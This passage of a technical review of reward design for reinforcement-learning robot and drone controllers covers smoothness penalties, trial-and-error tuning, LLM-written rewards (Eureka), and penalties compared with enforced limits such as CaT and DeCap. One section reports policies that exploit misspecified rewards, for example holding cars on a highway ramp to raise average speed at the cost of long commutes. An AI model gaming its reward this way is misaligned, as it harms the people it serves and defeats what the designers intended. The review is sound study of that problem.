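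Rudin and colleagues dealt with the problem in the training code they released for ANYmal and other robots. One setting replaces any negative total reward with zero to avoid trouble with early termination, according to a comment beside it. This can remove the incentive for smoother motion. Steps whose terms add up to −2 and −0.1 both count as zero, so the penalties no longer distinguish between policies when the motion is at its worst.

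A constant bonus for each step survived, such as the 0.05 for staying in the air in the Crazyflie reward, keeps that distinction, but the designer then has to guess how negative the other terms will get.

### Penalties under sparse rewards

Ahn and colleagues warn that penalizing changes in the action can increase oscillation when the task reward is sparse, meaning it arrives only occasionally. They cite a paper with an experiment on this effect and the two papers in which Song and colleagues develop LipsNet, a network that limits how sharply the policy responds to changes in its inputs.

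That experiment is by Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia*. They trained simulated cars that choose from a short list of actions, such as changing lanes or accelerating, and measured the share of steps on which the action differed from the previous one. Each time the action switched during training, they subtracted 0.05 from the reward. On a two-way road with slower cars to overtake, the penalty reduced switching with all three algorithms they tried. At an intersection, where the reward was sparse, they report that the penalty was counterproductive.

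Chen and colleagues conjecture that the penalty conflicted with the sparse reward and left the policies stuck in poor behaviour. This could explain why the cars might drive badly, but not why they switched actions more often. A car stuck under a switching penalty would probably repeat one action forever, which scores zero for switching.

The oscillation measure may be part of the explanation. It divides the number of switches by the length of the run, so a car that makes 6 switches in 30 steps scores 0.2, and one that crashes after 4 switches in 10 steps scores 0.4. A policy that rarely finds the reward and is penalized for every switch also has an incentive to end the run early. Either way, the evidence comes from one sparse-reward task with discrete actions, which is weak support for a general warning about motor commands.

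### Weights fitted to the simulator

Designers usually adjust weights by looking at simulated results, so the weights can overfit the simulator. In the Crazyflie tests by Molchanov and colleagues, the weight on rotation rate that did best in the detailed simulator was not the best in flight, so a designer with no drone to test would have followed the simulation results and chosen the wrong weight.

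Mysore and colleagues suspect that complicated rewards make this worse. That is plausible, because each extra weight must be tuned to simulated behaviour. But a simple reward does not protect against inaccurately simulated motors, such as those used to train the ANYmal policies that shook.

### Trial and error

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examines ten papers on self-driving cars trained by reinforcement learning. For eight of the papers, the researchers described how they had arrived at their rewards, and all had used trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained a policy, looked at the result and changed the weights or terms until the driving was satisfactory.

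Only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. The omissions matter because a weight means little without the other three. Suppose a motor level rises steadily from 0 to 1 over one second, with a penalty equal to the squared change at each step and a tracking penalty of 0.1 per step:

| Control rate | Total action-rate penalty | Total tracking penalty |
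|---|---|---|
| 50 steps per second | 50 × 0.02² = 0.02 | 5 |
| 100 steps per second | 100 × 0.01² = 0.01 | 10 |

Doubling the control rate makes smoothness count a quarter as much for this movement, even though the published weights stay the same. A discount factor of 0.99 also gives a horizon of about two seconds at the lower rate and one second at the higher rate.

Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), measured the consequences of this way of working. They surveyed 24 experts, of whom 92% had used trial and error for their latest reward. They also ran experiments in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The simulated animal can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry.

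A reward in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 such rewards, training animals with different discount factors, learning rates and algorithms. Some rewards that were among the best in one training set-up were among the worst in another. The rankings of the rewards by true score were largely uncorrelated between set-ups.

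A reward is called overfit if it beats some alternative in the set-up for which the designer chose it but loses to that alternative over a wider range of set-ups. Overfitting complicates comparisons between algorithms. If a designer tuned the reward with a certain component switched on, removing that component may make the policy worse only because the reward no longer suits the training.

In a second study, 30 experts chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same world. Of these experts, 68% overfitted the reward to their other choices, and 53% wrote a reward whose best policy did not do the task. Booth and colleagues trace many of the latter errors to experts mistakenly using the reward to rate how good each situation was, when the algorithm adds these ratings up over time.

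An example with invented ratings shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the reward is 1 when an animal is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and −1 when it is both. This order is sensible, since drinking is progress towards eating. Food and water are six moves apart. An animal that does the task properly eats for about ten steps until it is thirsty, then walks six steps to the water and six steps back. It earns 10 − 6 + 3 = 7 points in 22 steps, or 0.32 per step. An animal that stays at the water and drinks earns about 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35 per step, so the best policy under this reward never eats.

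Smoothness bonuses invite the same mistake, since a robot can collect them at every step by standing still.

The 53% figure is a poor guide to how many published controllers have a faulty reward. The grid world has no motors, its four-number rewards are simpler than any in robotics, and a walking robot's designer watches the robot and would notice if it never walked. But the figure does suggest that experience alone gives little protection against faulty rewards, since it comes from experts working on an easy problem.

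### Better training can expose a bad weight

A reward that works now may fail when training improves. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies on slightly wrong rewards for traffic control, epidemic response, blood glucose control and a video game, and also scored the policies on the intended reward. Some of the wrong rewards had the right terms but the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty on a car's acceleration. More capable policies, such as those with larger networks or longer training, often earned more of the wrong reward and less of the intended one.

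Sometimes the change was abrupt. In one traffic task, the intended reward was for short commutes, but the training reward was for high average speed. Small networks merged cars onto the highway reasonably well. Larger ones learned to hold cars back on the ramp, which kept the highway fast but gave the waiting cars very long commutes. A designer who tested only small networks would have had no warning of this failure.

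Dewey (2014) predicted such a trend and named it the reward engineering principle: as reinforcement learning systems become more general and autonomous, designing their rewards becomes more important and more difficult. The examples in the previous sections only partly support this. Humanoids are harder to control than four-legged robots, yet their rewards have recently become shorter. But designers moved some of their knowledge into other parts of the training, so a shorter reward does not mean they needed to know less.

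### Treating the reward as a clue

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) accept that designers will get rewards wrong. A designer checks that the reward works in the training scenarios they have in mind. The researchers therefore treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, given the setting in which it was written. Their method infers which true objectives would have made that reward a reasonable choice, then plans cautiously in new settings.

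Suppose a designer tunes a walking robot's reward using only dry floors and gives foot slip a small penalty. The small weight may mean that slipping is unimportant, or only that it never happened in training. These two readings lead to different behaviour on ice, where a cautious planner would avoid slipping. Booth and colleagues consider their results support for this approach, because their experts wrote rewards as rough indications of a goal. But the method needs a model of how designers choose rewards, and caution is a drawback on a machine that must move fast.

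*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score to help designers check a reward before relying on it. A person says which of several sets of recorded runs is better, and the score measures how well these preferences agree with the order of the sets' returns. A designer could use it to check whether a reward with a given smoothness weight ranks a calm, slightly slow flight above a fast, rough one. The score depends only on order, so potential-based shaping would not change it for runs with the same start. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the idea from tuning rewards by hand to learning them.

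The score's developers acknowledge that it is only as good as the preferences that go into it. For example, someone who judged NF1's flights from video would not notice that the motors were hot.

### Rewards written by language models

A computer can take over the trial and error of finding reward weights. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave the language model GPT-4 the source code of a simulated task and a short description of the goal. The model wrote 16 candidate rewards as code, and software trained a policy on each, then selected the best candidate using a separate measure of success. The model then received statistics on how each term of that reward had behaved during training, and wrote 16 new versions. After five rounds, the rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

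This is strong evidence that a language model can choose terms and weights at least as well as the people who wrote the benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about smoothness, because the search relies on information from its users. They supply source code that names every quantity in the simulator, including privileged information, and a success measure that a person has already written as a formula. For the benchmark's quadcopter, that measure was the negative distance to the target. Two candidate rewards that bring the drone equally close therefore tie, even if the motors run calmly under one and oscillate violently under the other.

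The follow-up project, *DrEureka* (2024), produced controllers for real robots and added a safety instruction to the task description. The model could turn that instruction into penalties, so the designer no longer had to pick the weights but still had to know that safety needed to be mentioned.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites several later systems of this type. RF-Agent organises the candidates as a tree and searches its branches. REvolve has people judge the resulting behaviour, so it needs no formula for success. This suits tasks such as driving, where a good formula is hard to write, but it has the weakness of any judgement by eye.

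Bryson's question could give these systems a better success measure. The designer would state the largest acceptable error and the largest acceptable motor change, and the software would count how many test runs stay within both. The designer would need to know these limits but not the weights. This still requires knowledge of the machine, and a lot of computing. Testing Eureka's 80 candidates at RE+AL's 50 minutes each would take about 67 hours, unless many computers shared the work. The winning reward could also be overfit in Booth's sense, because the search tests every candidate with the same algorithm and settings.

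### Motion learned from recordings

A designer can also replace some reward terms with examples of good movement. BeyondMimic rewards a humanoid for following one recording closely. An adversarial motion prior rewards the robot only for matching the style of recorded motion. This method trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish short pieces of recorded motion from the robot's own, and rewards the policy for motion that the discriminator classifies as recorded.

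*DAMP* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trained a 33-kilogram humanoid this way to cross stairs, slopes and kerbs without a camera. In simulation, removing the motion prior made the robot less stable on difficult ground. But the design includes 14 other reward terms with hand-set weights, from 3.0 for time with a foot in the air to −50 for a collision. The researchers evidently did not expect the recordings to make the commands smooth, since these terms include penalties on joint acceleration, energy and the second difference of the action. They also penalise the policy directly for reacting too steeply to its inputs.

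The designer must also choose the style reward's weight relative to the task and use a correct formula for it. Shen and colleagues print the formula as max(0, 1 − D/4), where D is the discriminator's output. They train D towards 0.5 for recorded motion and −0.5 for the robot's. The formula then gives a reward of 0.875 for motion that passes as recorded and 1.125 for motion that does not. This is probably a misprint, but anyone who copies it would train the robot to move unlike the recordings.

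Recordings of people contain joint positions but no motor commands, so they give no information about how a motor should be driven. A discriminator that compares joint movements is also unlikely to detect rapid jitter in the commands, because soft joints like those of the BeyondMimic humanoid barely move in response.

Shen and colleagues add that motion priors depend on high-quality demonstrations and often generalise poorly. Good demonstrations are available for humanoids because people can be recorded walking, running and climbing stairs. A drone's designer could use flight logs that include motor commands, and a smooth log would be a direct example of what the motors should do. But those logs have to come from a controller that already flies smoothly, such as the PID controller that RE+AL's designers took their thrust target from.

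## Safety: penalties compared with enforced limits

A poor smoothness weight usually reduces accuracy or battery life, but a poor crash penalty can lead to a crash that destroys the machine or injures someone. The penalty sets how much return the policy must gain to justify risking a crash, so the policy may still take that risk. A designer who wants to rule out a risk can instead set a limit on it and train the policy to do as well as possible within that limit.

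### The price of a crash

Suppose a drone can take a shortcut that adds 5 to its return but has a 1% chance of ending in a crash. If a crash lowers the return by P, the shortcut changes the expected return by

5 − 0.01·P

This is positive when the penalty P is below 500, so the best policy then takes the shortcut and crashes in one run out of a hundred.

To set the penalty, the designer needs to know both the reward the shortcut adds (5) and its crash risk (1%). A penalty of 600 prevents this shortcut but not another that adds 10 at the same risk. If the simulator underestimates the risk as 0.5%, the penalty must exceed 1,000 to prevent the shortcut in training. A policy trained with a penalty of 600 then takes the shortcut, and the real drone crashes twice as often as the simulated one.

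*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* applies similar arithmetic to published rewards for self-driving cars. A car can stay parked, complete its trip or crash halfway. Driving and parking break even when

return for parking = p·(return for a completed trip) + (1 − p)·(return for a crash)

where p is the share of trips completed. If the three returns are 0, 100 and −900, then p = 0.9, or nine completed trips per crash. With 10-kilometre trips, that is one crash every 95 kilometres.

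Nine of the ten papers gave enough information for this calculation. Under seven of the nine rewards, driving to a certain crash scored higher than staying parked. All nine had break-even crash rates above a rough estimate of the crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, and even the strictest reward's was 2,000 times that estimate. One of the nine was for a racing game, where realistic safety doesn't matter.

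Much larger penalties also cause problems. In the example above, a break-even rate of one crash per million kilometres requires a crash return of about −10 million. A critic that must fit such large values may not distinguish small differences in smoothness, as probably happened with Neuroflight. The car may also learn to stay still, as ANYmal did under heavy penalties. The paper, too, suggests raising the penalty gradually.

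### A limit in place of a price

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer defines a cost c, measured at each step and kept separate from the reward. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

among those for which the expected value of

c₀ + γ·c₁ + γ²·c₂ + …

is at most a limit d. For a crash, c could be 1 on the step where it happens and 0 otherwise. Ignoring discounting, the second sum is then the chance of a crash per run. With a limit of 0.1%, the designer no longer needs to know that the shortcut is worth 5.

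However, this limit applies to an average. If a policy takes the shortcut in one run out of ten, it crashes in 0.1% of all runs, so it satisfies the limit while still taking the risk. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) uses limits on averages and on the share of time that something bad happens. The table compares these two kinds of limit with one that applies at every step.

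| Type of limit | Example | Behaviour it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Average | foot speed on the ground averages at most 0.2 m/s | a foot that is still 90% of the time and slides at 2 m/s for the rest |
| Share of time | joints exceed their torque range at most 2.5% of the time | very large torques during that 2.5% |
| Every step | torque never exceeds 3 newton-metres | constant torque just under the limit |

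### When a penalty works as well as a limit

The earlier one-step example shows how penalties and limits are related. The error is 1, the reward is −(1 − a)², and the action a must not exceed 0.5. The best permitted action is 0.5, and relaxing the limit slightly would raise the reward by 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 per unit of relaxation. This rate is the limit's *shadow price*. In the drone example, the shadow price is 500 points per unit of crash probability.

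Suppose the designer replaces the limit with a penalty of λ for each unit by which a exceeds 0.5. If λ is at least 1, the best action is 0.5, the same as with the limit. If λ is 0.5, the best action is 0.75. When the error is 2, the shadow price rises to 3, and with λ at 1 the best action is 1.5, three times the intended maximum.

A penalty on the square of the excess never quite reproduces the limit. For an error of 1 and a limit of 0.5, penalty weights of 1, 9 and 99 give actions of 0.75, 0.55 and 0.505. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties generally need an infinite weight to match a limit, and that large weights can make training noisier and the policy too cautious.

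Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in simulated buildings in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* Their model-based controller chose heating and ventilation settings. They either set the comfortable temperature range as a limit or penalized how far the temperature went outside it, and kept everything else the same. Lower scores are better.

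| Treatment of comfort | 30 training scenarios | 48 new buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty, weight 100,000 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty, weight 10,000 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
| Penalty, weight 3,000 | 9.14 | 52.97 |

The best penalty weight in training, 10,000, performed 3.9% worse than the enforced limit on the new buildings. The same weight was 11.6% worse in Phoenix and no different in Atlanta, because the shadow price of comfort varies with building and climate.

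The enforced limit does worse when comfort is worth less than the resources needed to provide it. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the scores with comfort weighted a hundredth as much, the best penalty beat the limit by 28%.

### A multiplier that rises while the limit is broken

Training can search for the right weight automatically. The policy maximises r − λ·c, and after each round of training the software updates the weight λ, called the multiplier:

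new λ = max(0, λ + η·(measured cost − limit))

The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it. The step size η sets how fast the multiplier changes.

In the one-step example, the cost is a and the limit is 0.5, so the best action for a given multiplier is 1 − λ/2. With η = 1, the multiplier approaches the shadow price of 1:

| Round | Multiplier | Action |
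|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.563 |
| Eventually | 1 | 0.5 |

If the error were 2, the same rule would find the new shadow price of 3. With η = 5, however, the multiplier alternates forever between 0 and 2.5, and the action between 1 and −0.25. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such oscillation a widely recognised problem, even with a single multiplier. One remedy is to adjust the multiplier with a PID controller, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains.

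Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that a step size is still easier to choose than a penalty weight. They trained a classifier whose average output had to reach a set level. Of the 20 step sizes they tried, 15 brought it to that level, but none of the same 20 values worked as a fixed penalty weight. A finer search might have found a weight that worked, and the task was not a control problem.

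Ramirez and colleagues recommend limits for non-negotiable requirements and penalties for preferences. By that standard, a motor's maximum temperature calls for a limit, while smoothness beyond what is needed to prevent damage is mostly a preference.

The multiplier gives little protection during training. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) points out that the multiplier takes many updates to grow from near zero, and the robot can break the limit in the meantime.

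Chen and colleagues also trained PPO policies for their buildings with a fixed penalty, a multiplier and a *projection*, which replaces each action with the nearest one that a model predicts will keep the room comfortable. The table gives losses in thousandths per step, where lower is better.

| Treatment | Discomfort, 50,000 steps | Discomfort, 3 million steps | Total loss, 50,000 steps | Total loss, 3 million steps |
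|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 21.9 | 21.2 | 92.3 | 47.1 |
| Multiplier | 21.3 | 1.6 | 93.2 | 28.0 |
| Projection | 0.14 | 0.13 | 61.4 | 57.2 |

The projection kept rooms comfortable from the start, but it requires a model that links each action to the next temperature. Energy use and emissions under the projection worsened after about 1.3 million steps, and the researchers have not established why. The multiplier had the lowest final loss, although the final figures come from only two training runs per method.

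The fixed penalty failed even though its weight was about four times the shadow price. At that weight, the policy that maximized the reward would have kept the rooms comfortable, but training did not find it. A designer can therefore set a large enough penalty weight and still get an unsafe policy.

### Ending runs with a probability

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "Constraints as Terminations", enforce limits without a multiplier. Whenever the robot breaks a limit, training treats the run as ending with probability

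δ = p_max · min(violation / largest recent violation, 1)

If the robot breaks several limits at once, only the largest δ counts. The simulated robot keeps moving, but the algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later ones by 1 − δ.

Suppose a knee with a torque limit of 3 newton-metres reaches 3.5, the largest recent violation was 1 newton-metre, and p_max is 0.25. Then δ = 0.125, and the robot loses an eighth of its remaining return. Ten such steps in a row would leave 26% of it. Because the loss grows with the violation, the policy has an incentive to reduce violations even before it can avoid them entirely.

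Chane-Sane and colleagues set p_max to 1 for "hard" limits, which covered foot impacts and collisions of the knees or body. For all other limits, including torque and action rate, they used "soft" limits, raising p_max from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. When they made every limit hard, the robot learned nothing and scored zero, probably because an untrained robot is always breaking some limit. With both hard and soft limits, their simulated four-legged Solo-12 exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% under their version of an earlier constrained method, and got 15% more reward than it did under that method.

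On the real Solo-12, these policies succeeded in 79% of attempts at stairs, a slope and a high platform, and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. When the researchers also turned the walking command into a limit, success rose to 91% and violations to 1.7%.

CaT still lets a policy break a soft limit when the extra reward outweighs the penalty. Suppose a robot expects a remaining return of 30, and breaking a limit would add 5 at δ = 0.125. Breaking the limit gives 35 × 0.875 ≈ 30.6, which is more than 30, so the best policy breaks it. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues, who use CaT for their lunar robot, therefore call soft limits strong preferences rather than guarantees.

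A hard limit removes this trade-off when a violation is certain, but not when it is only a risk. Suppose the drone's remaining return is V without the shortcut, and the shortcut adds 5 but carries a 1% risk of a crash that forfeits the entire return. The shortcut then gives 0.99·(V + 5) on average, which is better than V whenever V is below 495. The effective penalty for a crash is therefore the remaining return, which the designer did not choose as a safety threshold.

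### Fewer reward terms, more limits

Kim and colleagues tested whether limits reduce the work of designing a reward. Their reward-only design for walking robots had 12 terms, and earlier designs they list had between 6 and 14. With limits, they needed only three reward terms: following the velocity command, low torque and smooth actions.

Removing nine reward terms and adding eleven limits increased the complete specification from 12 parts to 14. However, many of the limits are easier to set, because software can read the allowed joint speeds and torques from the robot's description file, and a designer can state a minimum foot height in centimetres. Smoothness stayed in the reward as a penalty on the first and second differences of the joint targets.

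The researchers trained seven robots weighing 11 to 135 kilograms, including the two-legged Atlas. They adjusted only the torque weight by hand, though they also adapted several limits to each robot's size and shape.

When the designs tuned for a robot called Raibo were applied to ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy, the design with limits worked about as well as before, while the reward-only design followed commands poorly and used unnatural joint angles. This is good evidence that limits transfer better than reward weights, although it comes from one pair of robots. On Raibo, the reward-only design initially tracked commands better, but the design with limits caught up once it used the same exponential tracking term.

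In a separate toy example, Kim and colleagues needed nine rounds of tuning to fix three faults with penalties, and three with limits. They chose the sequence of penalty weights themselves, so the exact number of rounds saved means little. The example still illustrates a real difference, because limits for body contact, foot slip and gait worked at the first value they tried, whereas raising one penalty weight could make another fault worse.

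### Separate limits for a humanoid's arms and legs

Panchal and colleagues went further and removed smoothness from the reward. Their method, DeCap, builds on CaT but sets separate limits for the upper and lower body, because a walking humanoid must move its legs quickly while its arms can stay fairly still.

| Limit | Upper body | Lower body |
|---|---|---|
| Action rate (rad/s) | 5 | 20 |
| Joint acceleration (rad/s²) | 20 | 600 |
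| Torque (newton-metres) | 4 | 20 |
| Joint speed (rad/s) | 1.5 | 10 |

DeCap also penalises the policy before it reaches a limit. The termination probability rises from zero at 70% of the limit to 0.5 at the limit for the upper body, or 0.25 for the lower body. It continues to rise beyond the limit. The rise is steepest at the start, so an arm joint at 85% of its limit already has a termination probability of 0.375. The effective limits are therefore considerably tighter than those in the table.

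The DeCap study compared DeCap with two rewards and three other methods on a simulated Unitree G1. One reward penalised the first difference of the action, and the other penalised both the first and second differences. N-IPO is the study's version of the method Kim and colleagues used, and Lipschitz-constrained policies limit how sharply actions respond to observations. A lower action rate means smoother actions, and task return measures how well the robot follows the commanded horizontal velocity.

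| Method | Upper-body action rate | Lower-body action rate | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-difference penalty | 4.57 | 11.99 | 39.0 |
| First- and second-difference penalties | 1.72 | 5.92 | 36.0 |
| Lipschitz-constrained policies | 1.76 | 8.75 | 30.7 |
| CaT | 1.63 | 6.70 | 34.2 |
| N-IPO | 1.57 | 9.06 | 32.0 |
| DeCap without early penalty | 0.83 | 5.99 | – |
| DeCap | 0.65 | 5.02 | 35.0 |

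Adding a second-difference penalty more than halved both action rates. The resulting reward beat the three other methods on the lower body, roughly matched them on the upper body and had a higher task return than any of them. Limits in general therefore give a designer little advantage over a well-designed reward.

DeCap improved on that reward by 62% for the upper body and 15% for the lower body, but its task return was 3% lower. Most of the upper-body gain probably comes from the tight arm limits, since DeCap without the early penalty already achieved much of it. The CaT policy was at a disadvantage because it had the loose leg limits for its whole body. Panchal and colleagues did not test a reward with a heavier smoothness penalty on the arms than on the legs, so it is unclear whether limits were necessary for this improvement.

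The early penalty itself needs tuning. Starting it at 50% of the limit made training collapse, and the share of steps on which an arm joint exceeded its action-rate limit rose from 0.12% to 4.02%. A steeper penalty almost eliminated violations but raised the velocity error from 0.30 to 0.38 metres per second.

On the real G1, averaged over three walks, the upper body improved and the lower body's action rate barely changed:

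| Measurement | Two-penalty reward | CaT | DeCap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-body action rate | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Upper-body acceleration | 3.82 | 3.77 | 1.75 |
| Upper-body energy | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Lower-body action rate | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| Lower-body acceleration | 11.37 | 11.20 | 10.72 |
| Lower-body energy | 4.19 | 4.09 | 3.06 |

The upper-body action rates vary so much that their ranges overlap (0.25 ± 0.12 and 0.10 ± 0.09), but the difference in acceleration is clear. The legs also used 27% less energy, although DeCap had not reduced their energy use in simulation.

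Motion sensors on the head, torso and wrist measured how much the robot shook on five surfaces. The table gives average rotation rates in radians per second, first for the two-penalty reward and then for DeCap.

| Surface | Head | Torso | Wrist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 0.40 → 0.28 | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.51 → 0.41 |
| Grass | 0.60 → 0.44 | 0.55 → 0.38 | 0.63 → 0.42 |
| Gravel | 0.61 → 0.56 | 0.58 → 0.49 | 0.68 → 0.56 |
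| Slopes | 0.53 → 0.52 | 0.48 → 0.45 | 0.59 → 0.48 |
| Inverse slopes | 0.59 → 0.54 | 0.51 → 0.46 | 0.65 → 0.49 |

The robot shook less with DeCap than with the two-penalty reward in all 15 comparisons. Most of the differences are smaller than the reported spread, so their consistent direction is better evidence than any single figure. The robot was also tested with a 1.2-kilogram weight in its right hand, which neither policy had encountered in training. It completed every DeCap run unaided, but with the two-penalty reward an operator had to step in to keep it stable.

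### What the designer must know to set a limit

To set a limit, the designer needs a measurable cost and a sensible threshold for it. DeCap computes its costs from commands and joint readings, which are easy to obtain. A limit on foot slip or distance from people requires the same measurements as a penalty would.

A threshold has physical units, but someone still has to choose its value. Panchal and colleagues recorded the joint movements of an existing controller, set the leg limits near its normal range and put the arm limits towards the low end of what they observed. Setting these limits therefore required a working controller, as did setting RE+AL's thrust target. The arm limits also suit only tasks in which the arms do little, so a robot that has to wave or catch something would need new ones. The researchers list manual selection of limits as one of DeCap's main weaknesses and expect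 that other hardware may require retuning.

A threshold that suits one situation can do harm in another. Chane-Sane and colleagues limited body tilt to 0.1 radians only on flat ground. When they kept this and their other style limits active everywhere, success on the obstacles fell from 79% to 34%, because the robot has to tilt to climb. If no policy can satisfy a limit, a multiplier may keep growing, and the designer can at least notice the problem from that growth.

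A policy that meets a limit in training may not meet it later. In the building experiments, discomfort under the multiplier kept falling in training but rose from 0.6 to 1.6 thousandths on test scenarios. A projection acts on every step, but it keeps only the model's predicted temperature within the limit, and the real temperature may differ. Measurements on the real machine are more convincing. Kim and colleagues recorded about 25 minutes of outdoor walking with Raibo. Violations of the joint angle, speed and torque limits all stayed below 1%, against an allowed 2.5%.

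Rare events are much harder to check through test runs than common ones. To be 95% confident that a drone crashes in fewer than 0.1% of runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a crash. Few teams can fly that many, and if they use a simulator instead, the result depends on how accurately it reproduces the causes of crashes.

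## Smoothing the policy without changing the reward

*Policy regularisation* adds a penalty to the training loss, the number that the algorithm lowers when it adjusts the network's weights, without changing the reward. This penalty acts on the network itself, whereas reward penalties and limits are based on the runs that the policy produces. Most later methods build on CAPS, which Mysore and colleagues also flew on the NF1 drone.

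### CAPS step by step

Let J be the algorithm's own measure of how good the policy is, such as the critic's rating of its actions. CAPS trains the network to maximise

J − λ_T·L_T − λ_S·L_S

where

L_T = ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖

L_S = ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖

Here π(s) is the action the policy chooses in state s, and ‖·‖ is the straight-line distance between two actions. The temporal term L_T compares the actions at two successive states. The spatial term L_S compares the actions at a state and at s̄_t, a copy of that state with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ added. The weights λ_T and λ_S set how much each term counts.

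Suppose a policy multiplies a single error by a gain of 10. Two successive errors recorded in training are 0.10 and 0.08, and the noisy copy of the first is 0.11. The policy's actions are then 1.0, 0.8 and 1.1, so L_T = 0.2 and L_S = 0.1. Lowering the gain to 5 would halve both.

Mysore and colleagues expected the temporal term to be enough when the simulator is accurate, and the spatial term to help when sensor noise or unfamiliar physics pushes the machine into slightly different states.

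### Why the correction reaches the network directly

In the example, the penalty L_T is 0.02 times the gain, so the software can calculate exactly how the penalty changes with the gain from one recorded pair of states. For a real network, it uses automatic differentiation to calculate how the penalty changes with each weight.

When a penalty is part of the reward, the algorithm receives only the total reward, not the penalty's formula. TD3 therefore depends on its critic to estimate how the penalty changes with the action, while PPO tries slightly different actions and checks which ones turned out better than expected. Suppose a motor's average command is 0.5, its previous command was 0, and the penalty is the squared change. The true slope of the penalty is 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the exploration noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and unrelated events make the return vary by 1, PPO's estimate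 of the slope from a single sample has a spread of about 10. Reducing that spread to 0.1 takes about 10,000 samples. Fast simulators collect that many in moments, so differentiating the penalty directly matters most when data is scarce or the critic is poor.

With direct smoothing, the policy also doesn't need to observe the previous command, because the reward doesn't depend on it. The smoothing penalty compares the policy's intended actions, before exploration noise is added, whereas a squared action-rate penalty in the reward penalizes the noise too. If the noise is independent at each step with a standard deviation of 0.1, it adds 0.02 per motor to the average squared change, even when the intended command stays constant.

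The drawback of CAPS is that L_T takes the recorded states as given and makes the actions at those states more alike. Under a reward penalty, a policy can learn to brake early to avoid an abrupt command later. The gradient of L_T contains no information about such delayed effects, although the gradient of J still includes the delayed effects of actions on the task itself.

### Benchmark results

On the toy problem from the opening section, CAPS brought TD3's switch-like policy much closer to the ideal straight line. Mysore and colleagues then tested it with four algorithms on four simulated tasks, training 11 policies for each combination. CAPS lowered the average smoothness score in all 16 combinations. The table shows results for two of the tasks, first without CAPS and then with it. Smoothness scores are multiplied by 1,000.

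| Algorithm | Pendulum return | Pendulum smoothness | Ant return | Ant smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | −146 → −188 | 47.6 → 7.1 | 225 → 253 | 2.7 → 1.3 |
| SAC | −140 → −166 | 9.3 → 4.9 | 3,366 → 4,209 | 6.5 → 6.1 |
| TD3 | −153 → −173 | 43.9 → 5.9 | 3,088 → 3,872 | 9.1 → 7.9 |
| PPO | −669 → −590 | 9.3 → 8.1 | 3,735 → 4,257 | 6.1 → 1.6 |

On the pendulum, DDPG, SAC and TD3 lost 13–29% of their return. Mysore and colleagues call this a nominal loss and explain that the smoother policies take longer to reach the goal. PPO's return rose, but its runs varied so widely (−669 ± 552) that the change means little. The gains on Ant are also within the spread between runs.

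Smoothing through the loss therefore still trades task performance for smoother control. Mysore and colleagues chose the penalty weights for each algorithm and task using preliminary tests, so the designer has to set this trade-off by hand here too.

### The Lipschitz constant

A function has Lipschitz constant K if, for every pair of inputs,

‖π(s₁) − π(s₂)‖ ≤ K·‖s₁ − s₂‖

The constant K limits how steep the policy can be. A policy that multiplies the error by 10 has K = 10, while one that jumps from −1 to 1 at zero error has no finite K, because its output changes by 2 between errors on either side of zero, however close they are.

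No known practical method computes the smallest K exactly for a large network, so the methods below approximate it. Many use the *Jacobian*, a table of how much each action changes per unit change in each input. If the Jacobian's size never exceeds K, then K is a Lipschitz constant of the policy.

Kwak and Hwang point out that a single constant K for the whole policy cannot suit every region of the state space. A walking robot may need to react sharply while it recovers from a stumble and gently the rest of the time. Even with a low K, the action can change quickly if the state does.

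### Grad-CAPS: allowing steady change

The temporal term in CAPS penalises a command that rises steadily as much as one that zigzags by the same amount per step. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, drop the spatial term and penalise the change in the action's change instead:

‖(a_t − a_{t−1}) − (a_{t+1} − a_t)‖

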